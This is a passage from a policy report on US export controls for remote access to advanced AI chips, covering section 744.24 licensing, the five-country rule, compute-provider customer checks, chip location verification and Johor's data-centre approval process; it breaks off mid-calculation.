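BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for shipping the strongest chips to China. The January policy moved only chips below 21,000 TPP to case-by-case review, and only if the applicant met certain conditions, so an application to ship Blackwell chips to a company in Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. An application to let that company use the same chips in Malaysia faces no presumption of approval or denial.

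There is a reasonable argument for treating remote access differently from physical shipments, because a provider can cut off a remote customer and nobody can easily recover a chip from China. But the difference fits less well with the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated purpose of aligning the two. The rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS decides the first applications. Because it starts from a neutral position, BIS could approve rentals for insurance pricing and refuse them for general-purpose model training, or refuse nearly all of them, without amending the rule.

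### Services that began before the rule

Many data centres were already serving Chinese customers when the rule appeared. Section 744.24(b)(3) gives them 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue serving those customers above the threshold. The rule uses the word "obtain", so on a literal reading an application still pending with BIS is not enough.

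Under the preamble, the 90-day period applies to data centres with existing services. Press accounts have confused it with the treatment of pending sales. Johnson, for example, reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences. Shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster.

The penalty for providers that carry on past the February deadline is unusual. BIS says they will "face future export restrictions", but not that they will have violated the EAR. This is probably because an old service may involve no new transaction. The manufacturer shipped the chips years ago, the customer signed before the rule existed, and nothing happens on 17 February that looks like an export or a transfer. BIS can still refuse licences for the provider's next purchase or propose the company for the Entity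 List, and either would seriously threaten a business that has to replace its chips every few years.

The exemption for recommender systems appears to apply to existing services too, because the sentence in the preamble that creates it begins with "However" and directly follows the sentence on the 90 days. But Morrison Foerster says the relationship between the two provisions needs discussion, so a provider that intends to rely on the exemption would be wise to have evidence, before February, of what the chips are used for.

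Chinese-owned operators may well count as restricted customers themselves when they use their own servers. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) summarises BIS's assurance in May about chips bought without the necessary licence. That assurance dealt only with how an operator got its chips and does not authorise the operator to supply restricted customers above the new threshold.

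### Licences for five countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who uses the chips. A Malaysian hospital that buys AI servers to read its own scans is in principle subject to the same requirement as a provider with Chinese customers.

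BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that companies there will divert chips. Elsewhere in the preamble it calls the risk "unacceptable". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country account of its evidence.

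The Megaspeed investigation and the large Chinese rentals suggest why BIS listed the South-East Asian countries. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because none of the well-documented cases involves it, whereas Japan is not on the list even though Tencent rented computing power there. BIS may have left Japan off because the Tencent arrangement was a rental and not a suspected diversion. If so, the list addresses smuggling, while section 744.24 addresses rental and still requires a licence for the Osaka site.

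Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the five-country licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemption requires monthly reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports, and the American company must be the end user or ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips).

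The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which must wait for a licence to buy the same servers. BIS can defend this by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. But American companies can still have Chinese customers, and they remain subject to section 744.24. An American-owned data centre in Johor can therefore import chips without a licence only if it will not serve restricted customers above the threshold.

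The two parts combine as follows:

| Situation since 19 November 2026 | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| New chips for a Malaysian-owned provider in Malaysia | Yes, whoever its customers are |
| New chips for an American-owned provider in Malaysia without large restricted customers | No, but the supplier must report |
| New chips for a provider in Japan that will serve restricted customers above the threshold | Yes |
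| Chips already abroad, newly used above the threshold for restricted customers | Yes, before the service begins |
| Chips abroad that such customers were already using | Yes, by about 17 February 2027 |
| Chips in a data centre in the United States | Apparently not |

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Import restrictions would affect a country's other trade with the United States, which for Malaysia or Thailand is worth far more than any data centre. BIS may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

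### The legal basis

The rule requires a licence to supply a chip for use in a data centre that serves restricted customers on a large scale. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is itself an export, and the rule largely preserves its 2009 and 2014 opinions, which treated such a service as outside the EAR. In Wiley's reading, the rule does not entirely overturn the earlier position but "materially narrows the scope of the carve-out".

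For new exports, the rule is ordinary export law. BIS has long required licences for items that would otherwise need none when the exporter knows they are for missiles or chemical weapons. The Malaysian provider and the seller have no good argument that a chip made with American technology is outside BIS's jurisdiction, because BIS has kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for such chips.

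Later changes of use are somewhat more open to dispute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, covers a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. A provider could object that it remains the end user, and that its end use, selling computing time, is the same wherever the customer comes from. BIS answers that the new section makes serving restricted customers a separate end use. That is probably good enough for dedicated clusters, where one customer takes over identified machines for years, but it is less convincing for a shared pool, where no particular chip changes purpose when another customer opens an account.

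The argument is weakest for rentals that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. In the preamble, BIS writes that a licence is already required to export or transfer advanced chips "for" entities with a restricted headquarters or parent, whereas in its May guidance it described the same requirement as covering exports "to" them. The difference can matter because a chip that a Malaysian company buys and keeps does not go to a Chinese customer, but one could say that the company bought it for the customer, particularly if the customer paid in advance, as Alibaba's subsidiary did.

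If BIS took that view, some rentals that companies regarded as lawful would have needed licences all along. The view has some support, because the 2009 opinion concerned shared systems and the EAR treated a change of end user as a transfer long before November 2026. But BIS knew of the practice for years, asked the public in 2023 whether it should regulate compute providers, and did not tell the owners of dedicated clusters that they needed licences for ordinary commercial customers. A company facing a penalty would argue that it had relied on the agency's published position. BIS would have a much stronger case where the provider was in effect acting as a buyer for its customer.

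Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in BIS's powers over remote access, which the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would fill. An opponent of the rule could ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already had. That objection has some force against any claim to regulate computing services as such, but much less against a condition on the export of a chip, which BIS could impose without the bill. The Act would be most useful where the rule is weakest, because BIS could regulate the access itself without first finding an export or transfer.

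A lawsuit would also face procedural obstacles. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The Act also exempts BIS's export-control work from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agency decisions. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a complaint that an agency gave poor reasons. Most affected companies need BIS's goodwill for future licences, so they may prefer to object through the comment process.

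### Reception in Washington

The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) is the most enthusiastic response to the rule. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step" and said that America's most advanced AI chips were not for sale to its foremost enemy. The committee had been interested in the subject well before the rule, and intense congressional oversight was already expected when BIS released it.

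Much of the early criticism concerned who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was completing the text. Both accounts can be true if Commerce finished a draft that came from elsewhere.

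BIS issued the rule under its own authority, so its authorship does not affect its legal force. The authorship may affect how the rule works, because BIS officials will have to explain what a linked data centre is, decide how to count customers and rule on every licence application using a text that their own agency has publicly attributed to somebody else. A more favourable interpretation is that the Treasury and the White House now have a stake in making the rule succeed. The press release does not explain why BIS mentioned the authorship.

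Critics can also object to the procedure. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, which says agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. BIS, though, routinely uses them for export controls, including the main chip rules of 2022, 2023 and January 2025. Advance notice would have given restricted customers months to sign contracts and providers months to stockpile chips. But without it, companies are now asking basic questions about a control that already binds them.

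The more serious doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times asks how much of the diversion problem new licences can solve if the real weakness is enforcement of the old ones, and how the government will measure success. The Megaspeed case supports this concern, since Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and there were still no public charges when the rule appeared two years later. Section 744.24 gives BIS more to enforce, and enforcement depends on facts such as a customer's parent company and its share of a cluster, which do not appear in the customs records that exposed Megaspeed's imports.

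BIS's answer, as far as the rule gives one, is to make companies do most of the checking and to threaten their future supplies if they do it badly. That should work with a large provider that buys every new generation of chips, has lenders to reassure and would be badly hurt by being added to the Entity List. It will work less well with a company that investors set up for a single cluster, with no plans to buy another. The threat of "future export restrictions" after 17 February has little force against such a company, and BIS would need to show that continuing the service is itself a violation.

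## How operators can identify customers and report use

A compute provider that wants to comply with the November rule has to know where each customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer can use. It can work out the amount from its own contracts, but to locate the parent it has to rely on what the customer says and any records that can confirm it. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and proposals for compute providers borrow heavily from their know-your-customer rules, which require a business to establish who a client is before serving it.

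In the best-documented cases, providers probably had little trouble identifying the customer. If the press accounts are right, Speedmatrix knew it was running chips for Alibaba, and Aolani knew it was building a cluster for ByteDance. Neither had a general duty to tell BIS. In an American example from CNAS, Shenzhen University used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. This became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Most proposals therefore combine identification with some form of reporting to the government.

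### What a working check consists of

A provider has five things to establish, and any of them can change during a contract.

| What to establish | Useful evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, names of directors | The name, address or directors change |
| Ultimate parent | Shareholder records for each company up the chain, group accounts | Somebody buys the customer or a large stake in it |
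| Stated use | A signed description of the work, compared with the customer's business | The pattern of use no longer fits the description |
| Volume | Number and type of chips in the contract, chip-hours billed | The customer adds chips or opens another account |
| Resale | Contract terms, names of the reseller's large customers | The reseller takes on a new large customer |

The identity documents are usually easy to get. Egan and Heim point out that companies already keep most of them for their banks, and that a provider can check them against government registers.

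Tracing a customer's ownership takes more work. In the invented Johor example, the user is a young Singapore company whose entry in the company register might name a single shareholder, a holding company in another country. The provider then has to get the holding company's shareholder records and continue up the chain until it reaches a company that no other company controls. It also has to find out where that top company is headquartered, which may not be where it is registered. Alibaba's parent company, for instance, is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou.

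A bank's ownership check only partly shows whether a customer is restricted under the chip rules. Banks look for beneficial owners, the individuals who control a company or own at least 25 per cent of it, while the chip rules depend on companies and where they are headquartered. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore has a Chinese beneficial owner but is not restricted for that reason alone. A Shanghai company with hundreds of small shareholders is clearly restricted, though it may have no individual owner above 25 per cent. A provider that copies a bank's form could misclassify both companies.

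A customer's parent company can also change without any action by the customer. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore company that is already renting 2,000 H100s, the provider would probably need a licence to continue, even though the servers and users are the same. Contracts can require the customer to report a change of control before it happens.

### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim worked out the first widely discussed design for such checks in October 2023. They credit Microsoft with an earlier call for know-your-customer duties in AI. In January 2021, President Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, to counter foreign hackers.

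The proposed scheme would have applied only to very large users. The suggested threshold was about the amount of computation developers had used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have exceeded it. The government would have reviewed the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computation.

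Above the threshold, a provider would have identified the customer and all its beneficial owners, recorded in general terms what the work was for and asked about anyone the customer sublet the computing power to. It would have reported only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile could include customers who were on the Entity List, had strong ties to a country of concern, had unexplained funding or requested far more computing power than leading models normally need. The provider would have kept records of which customers it accepted and refused, and the government could have ordered it to suspend a customer who broke the rules.

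The 2,000 H100s in the Johor example show how the threshold would work. Over a two-year contract, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, they could perform:

2,000 chips × 17,520 hours = 35 million chip-hours

35 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the contract is well over the threshold and the provider would have checked the customer before signing. If the customer rented the same chips month by month, the provider would have to keep a running total. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which this customer would reach after about five and eight months. The customer would reach the threshold itself after nearly ten. These times depend heavily on the assumed efficiency of the chips. If the provider counted every chip at its theoretical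 peak, the total would reach the threshold in four months, so a scheme of this kind needs a standard way to convert hours into operations.

Under the November rule, the same cluster exceeds the limit on its first day. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below their threshold or clearly above it, which would have left few difficult cases. Such a clear split is less likely at 12 million TPP, because many ordinary businesses and universities have a use for several hundred chips.

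Egan and Heim's proposal also differed in purpose from the restriction BIS imposed in 2026. They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, arguing that American providers would lose market share and that China would be pushed towards its own chips. They wanted a licence requirement only for companies on the Entity List, with more targeted limits later if the reports showed a need for them. BIS restricted a whole class of customers without first having a reporting system that could show how much computing power they used.

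### The proposed US rule of January 2024

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed mandatory customer checks. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the rule would have applied to American cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers. The proposed rule was based on Trump's 2021 order and parts of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

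Each provider would have needed a written, risk-based programme for identifying customers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* predicted that foreign customers would face more detailed questions about their ownership and use of the service. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could have granted exemptions, or imposed prohibitions and conditions on customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

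The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, warned that its definition of cloud infrastructure included proxy services, domain-name lookup and the networks that keep copies of web pages close to readers. Few of these are related to training AI. A foreign shop that rented one ordinary web server from an American company might have had to prove its identity.

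Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. CNAS complained in June 2026 that there was no such duty, which suggests that the rule was still not in force.

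Part of the legal basis also disappeared in January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden AI order that supported the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remains in force, and the Federal Register (2025) notice that continued the national emergency over cyberattacks cites it. Commerce could therefore probably revive the identity checks, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports.

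Even if the rule had been finalised, it would have missed much of the activity in South-East Asia, because an independent Malaysian provider that owns its chips is neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American cloud service.

### Warning signs for chip sellers

Sellers can reach such a provider through its purchases, which is the approach BIS took in its May 2025 guidance. BIS listed eleven warning signs. Most of them help a seller judge whether the buyer is a real company that could plausibly use the chips:

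- a home address, with an order too large for personal use;
- an address that belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company;
- an address shared with, or similar to, that of a company on a US restricted list;
- little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of its website;
- a consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that has no evident need for large numbers of AI chips.

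Two other warning signs concern purchasing history. One is that a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other is that it received some before then but many more since. Demand for AI chips has grown so fast that nearly every large buyer shows one of these signs. They may be a good reason to ask questions, but they do little to help a seller decide which buyers to refuse.

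The data centre's written statement about its power and cooling is more useful, because BIS also wants the statement to confirm that the end user is authorised to operate there. The seller can then compare answers from two companies with different interests. A buyer that plans to send the chips elsewhere would need either real space in a data centre or a data centre operator willing to lie.

None of this would have stopped Indosat's purchase for INF Tech, because Indosat was an established company and the chips apparently went where it said they would. Of the eleven signs, the only one likely to apply was a provider's inability to confirm that all its users were headquartered outside China. That is also the only sign aimed directly at rental.

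### Conditions on H200 sales to China

The most detailed customer checks BIS has imposed so far apply to chips going to China itself. The January policy on the H200 (Federal Register, 2026) requires an exporter to submit a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and a list of intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

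If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that military users, weapons programmes and certain listed companies will not get remote access. The buyer must agree not to pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises it. This condition covers what the customer produces, which BIS had treated in 2009 as the customer's own business. In a bare-metal rental, the provider could do little more than get the same promise from its customer.

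Before each shipment, BIS requires an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to confirm the chips' performance, and the laboratory can choose its own sample. The policy does not require an outside auditor to check the list of remote users, but BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that BIS can do this well in China, where intermediaries can hide the real user and the United States has little leverage.

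Under the policy, from January to November 2026, a company selling H200s to a data centre in Shanghai had to tell BIS who would use them remotely. A company selling the same chips to an independent provider in Johor needed no licence, so it did not have to report the remote users, even if they were the same Chinese companies.

### What billing and usage records show

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's computing use without opening the customer's files. Its invoices show how many chip-hours the customer used, and the order usually specifies how the chips should be connected. A customer that wants thousands of chips on very fast links is probably planning to train a large model. Egan and Heim suggest using such details to decide when to ask the customer for an explanation.

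The pattern of use over time can also help operators tell training from serving users. A long training run tends to keep all the chips busy for days or weeks while they exchange data with one another. A chatbot or image service has more outside traffic, and its load often rises and falls over its users' day. This difference is not reliable, because a popular service can also keep a cluster busy around the clock. In 2023, Egan and Heim still described using network traffic to distinguish the two as a subject for research.

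Usage records cannot show what a model is for. A run that trains a model to plan missile strikes may look the same on an invoice as one that trains a model to answer customers' emails. The exemption for recommender systems is difficult to apply for the same reason. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted or sealed off while the chip is processing it, so the provider cannot inspect the work.

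Other records can help show who the customer is, including the network addresses from which people log in, the amount of data moving to and from a country, and the bank account that pays the bills. A link to China in any of these records can have an innocent explanation. For example, an employee travelling there might log in from a Shanghai hotel. Payment is probably the most informative, because few companies pay for computing that somebody else uses. If a company in Shanghai pays the invoices of a new Singapore customer, the operator has reason to ask why.

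A colocation landlord has none of this information, because the servers and customer accounts belong to other companies. If a tenant runs 2,000 H100s, the landlord's meter shows about 2.8 megawatts. The reading would be much the same whether the chips were training a Chinese company's model, serving a Malaysian bank's customers or doing both.

The landlord can use the power meter to check how many chips a tenant says it has. If a tenant declares 500 H100s, which would need about 0.7 megawatts, but draws 2.8 megawatts, the declaration is probably wrong. To learn who uses the chips, the landlord has to ask the tenant, who may have to ask a reseller. It makes more sense to require the landlord to get these answers and report obvious contradictions than to hold it responsible for identifying users it cannot see.

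### Where a chip is and who uses it

Location verification lets a chip's maker or a government check roughly where the chip is after it has been sold. One method is to send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a message within five milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres from the computer that sent the message. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, so that another machine cannot answer for it.

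Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some chips are operating in. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in February 2026 that the software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, and that Nvidia could not use it to switch a chip off. Early demonstrations of location verification were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to distinguish Johor from Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres away, but not to determine whether a chip is in Johor (Malaysia), Singapore or Batam (Indonesia), which are all within a few dozen kilometres of one another.

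That would still help BIS, which cannot inspect every data centre. Inspectors could start with chips that had stopped responding or appeared in the wrong region. If Megaspeed's Blackwell chips had carried working location software, investigators could have judged much better whether any had left South-East Asia. A chip's failure to respond would not prove diversion, because a chip in storage cannot respond either.

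The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips that need an export licence. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with its location verification feature.

Such a law would help much more against smuggling than against unlicensed rental. The Blackwell chips near Osaka were reportedly where Datasection had installed them, so even a perfect location system would not have flagged anything while Tencent used them from China. Because the chip's reply gives only its own position, an investigator who wanted to know who was using it would have to match its serial number with the provider's customer records, which are only as reliable as the provider's checks on its customers.

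### Costs and privacy

Egan and Heim expected bank-style checks to cost compute providers far less than they cost financial institutions, because only a few compute customers would be large enough to matter. For comparison, they cited an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

Even at the lower threshold in the November rule, the cost of tracing a customer's ownership looks manageable for long contracts. At the May 2026 price of about $2.65 an hour, a customer renting 758 H100s for a year pays about $17.6 million. Even a $100,000 check would be about 0.6 per cent of that bill. The same check would cost more than a quarter of the income from renting out 800 chips for a week. Costs would also rise if BIS adds a provider's restricted customers together, because the provider would need to know the parent of every small customer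 too.

The privacy objection is that the government would be watching private computing. CNAS answers that the government would receive customers' identities, not the content of their work, and compares this with banks, which report suspicious activity without putting everyone's finances under surveillance. That answer is fair for a scheme limited to names, owners and volumes of use, but less reassuring if the authorities also want to detect customers who divide their work among several accounts or providers.

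Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology said that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. That would reduce the November rule's threshold to 1.2 million TPP, or about 75 H100s, and bring in many start-ups and university laboratories. Providers might also have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of work across accounts. Most of the people affected would be doing nothing wrong. Splitting is less of a threat to the rule's purpose when the job is training one large model, because distant chips work together poorly. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some evasion rather than monitoring everyone above the lower threshold.

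### False answers and independent checks

A customer willing to hide its parent company will probably also sign a false declaration. The signed declaration still helps an honest provider show that it asked, and it gives prosecutors a specific statement to disprove, as in Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed.

A more serious weakness is that a provider depends on the customers it is supposed to question, much as DayOne depends on its largest tenant. If the provider decides that no licence is necessary, BIS normally does not find out, so it cannot correct a mistake.

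The history of American banking suggests that enforcement strongly affects whether companies comply with reporting rules. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers adapted by splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which Congress later made a crime in itself.

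Audits would reduce reliance on providers' own statements. The site visits that BIS recommends are not enough, because counting servers doesn't show who logs in to them. An auditor would also need to sample large customers, trace their ownership again from original records, and compare their contracts with the chip-hours billed. Egan and Heim suggest that government teams could also do spot checks, which is feasible while there are few very large customers. In Malaysia or Singapore, American officials would need the company's consent or the host government's help.

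Contracts can impose the same duties on every reseller in a chain. In the Johor example, the compute provider could require the reseller to name any customer with more than a set number of chips, report changes in that customer's ownership and accept audits. It could also reserve the right to cut off access if an answer proved false. Resellers may resist, because a supplier that knows who their customers are can offer them a lower price directly. Resellers could instead give the names to an independent auditor, who would tell the supplier only whether each customer was restricted and how many chips it had. These terms work as long as every reseller passes them on. The supplier has no contract with the final user, and its main remedy against a dishonest reseller is to stop supplying it.

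A provider cannot see what its customers rent elsewhere, and shared registers would help fill that gap. Egan and Heim propose that providers exchange information about large customers, but warn that American competition law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. To resolve this, they recommend guidance from the antitrust authorities or protection in a statute. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. It works only if both lists use the same name for the same customer. If two providers each served a different Singapore subsidiary of one Shanghai group, their lists would not show a match unless both had already traced their customer to the parent.

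Employees, such as the engineers who run the job, may be a better source than any of these records when a customer is determined to deceive. Egan and Heim suggest paying people who report violations, as the United States does for money laundering.

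## What planning, power and water authorities check

A data centre's developer has to obtain land, electricity and water years before the centre has any users to identify. At each step, a public body or regulated utility can refuse, so it could in principle ask who will use the building. In Johor, these authorities ask mostly about how much power and water the project will use. They ask few questions about customers, and they use the answers to check that the project is real.

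An operator applying today to build the 10-megawatt hall in the earlier example would need a supply of about 13 megawatts, including power for cooling.

### An application in Johor

The operator would start with the federal government, which in July 2025 made the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) the principal agency for approving new data centres and expansions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025). A task force led by the trade and digital ministries must also approve each new project. W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026) reports that the task force wants proof of finance and "offtake agreements", contracts in which customers commit to take capacity. The purpose is economic, as officials want to secure investment that will arrive and avoid building power plants for customers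 who never come.

The government also considers, in general terms, what a data centre is for. The Star's *Only data centres that benefit Malaysia allowed to set up shop* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim telling parliament that Malaysia had limited new data centres, especially those unrelated to AI. Federal policy therefore favours the data centres most likely to hold controlled chips.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether MIDA asks about a customer's parent company. Baker McKenzie found in August 2025 that applicants had to complete a prescribed form, but that MIDA had published no guideline on the supporting documents. The published conditions for tax incentives cover other matters: Deloitte's *Guidelines and Procedures for the Application of Digital Ecosystem Acceleration (DESAC) scheme* lists the types of business that qualify, and the trade ministry's *Guidelines for Sustainable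 Data Centre* covers efficiency. Foreign investors may need further approvals under land law, as Conventus Law notes, but these apply to the investor and not to its future tenants.

The application then goes to a state committee that Johor set up in June 2024. Bernama's *Plan Malaysia Johor To Draft Guidelines For Data Centre Development* (2024) lists its members, who come from MIDA, the federal digital-economy agency MDEC, the state's investment-promotion body, the land and environment departments, the electricity utility and the water company. The committee advises local councils before they consider an application, but in practice it can also reject one. By November 2024 it had turned down four of 14 applications from overseas operators, some because their sites lacked adequate utilities and could have strained the local water supply, according to Malay Mail (2024).

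PLANMalaysia Johor's *Borang Senarai Semak Permohonan Perancangan Pusat Data* (2025), the committee's checklist, is the best official evidence of what applicants must disclose. Applicants must state whether the site will be colocation or "hyperscale" (a very large facility for a company such as Google or Microsoft), how much power its computers will draw, how much electricity and water it will need in each phase, three measures of efficiency, the number of jobs and the value of the investment. They must also name the landowner or developer, and the data-centre operator "if relevant".

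The checklist also requires a list of potential clients, with details of any who have already signed. Applicants supply two copies of this list, for MDEC, and 26 copies of the site plan, for all the agencies. The checklist does not specify what the client list must contain, and nothing else on it concerns clients, so an applicant could apparently meet the requirement with company names alone.

The developer next needs planning permission from the local council under the Town and Country Planning Act 1976. The national guidance is PLANMalaysia's *Planning Guideline for Data Centre* (2024), which covers developments of more than one megavolt-ampere (MVA), roughly one megawatt. Councils consider zoning, flood risk, distance from homes, noise and the look of the building. The guideline expressly excludes the data centre's activities and operation. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Data Centres Under the Environmental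 Spotlight* similarly advises company directors that this permission covers only land use.

The 13-megawatt hall counts as medium-sized, and the ordinary procedure takes up to 99 days. Projects on planned industrial estates can use a faster 29-day procedure, but not if the owner intends to rent out the premises. A colocation operator therefore has to tell the council that it will have tenants, but the council has no reason under the guideline to ask who they are.

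The operator signs an electricity supply agreement with Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), Malaysia's national utility, and declares how much power it will need each year. The state checklist also requires a report on the operator's demand and the route of its cables. These requirements are meant to match supply with demand and recover the cost of the connection. According to the research firm BMI, quoted in Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), operators must now also show that they have access to their own power and water before they connect to the grid.

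Ranhill SAJ, Johor's water company, wants a report on expected consumption and evidence of cooling technology that replaces water. The main ground for refusal is harm to other users. Saidina (2026), in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*, reports that the authorities will not allow a new data centre if the company cannot secure enough water without affecting households. At the trade ministry's recommended maximum of 2.2 cubic metres per megawatt-hour, the 10-megawatt hall would use:

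10 MW × 24 hours × 2.2 = 528 cubic metres, or 528,000 litres, a day

That is about 6 per cent of the water that all of Johor's data centres used in mid-2025, so the water company has good reason to care about the hall. But water use depends on the cooling system and the weather, and a hall of AI chips with closed-loop cooling may use less than a hall of ordinary servers without it.

| Body | Main grounds for refusal | What it asks about customers |
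|---|---|---|
| MIDA and the federal task force | Little benefit to Malaysia, no committed demand or finance | Offtake agreements |
| Johor's coordination committee | Inadequate utilities, poor efficiency, unsuitable location | A list of potential and signed clients |
| Local council | Zoning, safety, noise or design | Nothing in the national guideline |
| TNB | Insufficient supply or grid capacity | Nothing on the state checklist |
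| Ranhill SAJ | Insufficient water | Nothing on the state checklist |

None of the published requirements covers a client's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, or the work the chips will do. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. This appears to conflict with officials collecting some customers' names, but the two are largely consistent because a client who has signed with the operator may be several contracts away from the end user. In the invented hall, the list would have named only the chip owner, and some of the companies further down the chain might not have existed when the operator filed it.

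Nvidia may know more about the users of some Malaysian sites than the Malaysian authorities do. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to give it some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer.

### Power reserved ahead of demand

Offtake agreements became important because operators had been asking for much more electricity than they used. In June 2025 Malaysia's data centres consumed 603 megawatts, about 47 per cent of the 1,276 megawatts they had declared. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that the Energy Commission, the electricity regulator, suspected speculative applications after comparing actual consumption with how firmly end customers had committed. So a Malaysian regulator has already examined operators' customers, though only to judge whether they would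 use the capacity.

Developers have legitimate reasons to reserve power early. Major grid projects typically take five to ten years, according to Xinhua, while DayOne can build a data centre in about a year. A developer that waits for a customer to sign before requesting a grid connection may lose that customer to a competitor with power ready. Large customers also tend to fill a site in phases, so a new data centre can run at half its eventual load even if the developer didn't overstate how much power it needed.

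Another motive is to hold capacity for a particular group of customers. The former project manager Mustaffa interviewed said operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity ahead of AI demand, with half reserved for Chinese clients. He said they did this to lock in the price, and that the profit could outweigh any penalty for not using the power.

His account of the incentive is plausible. Under the supply agreement, an operator must use 85 per cent of its declared demand during the first four years or pay RM8.50 a month for each kilowatt of the shortfall. If it declares 100 megawatts and uses 40, and the shortfall counts from the 85 per cent mark, it owes:

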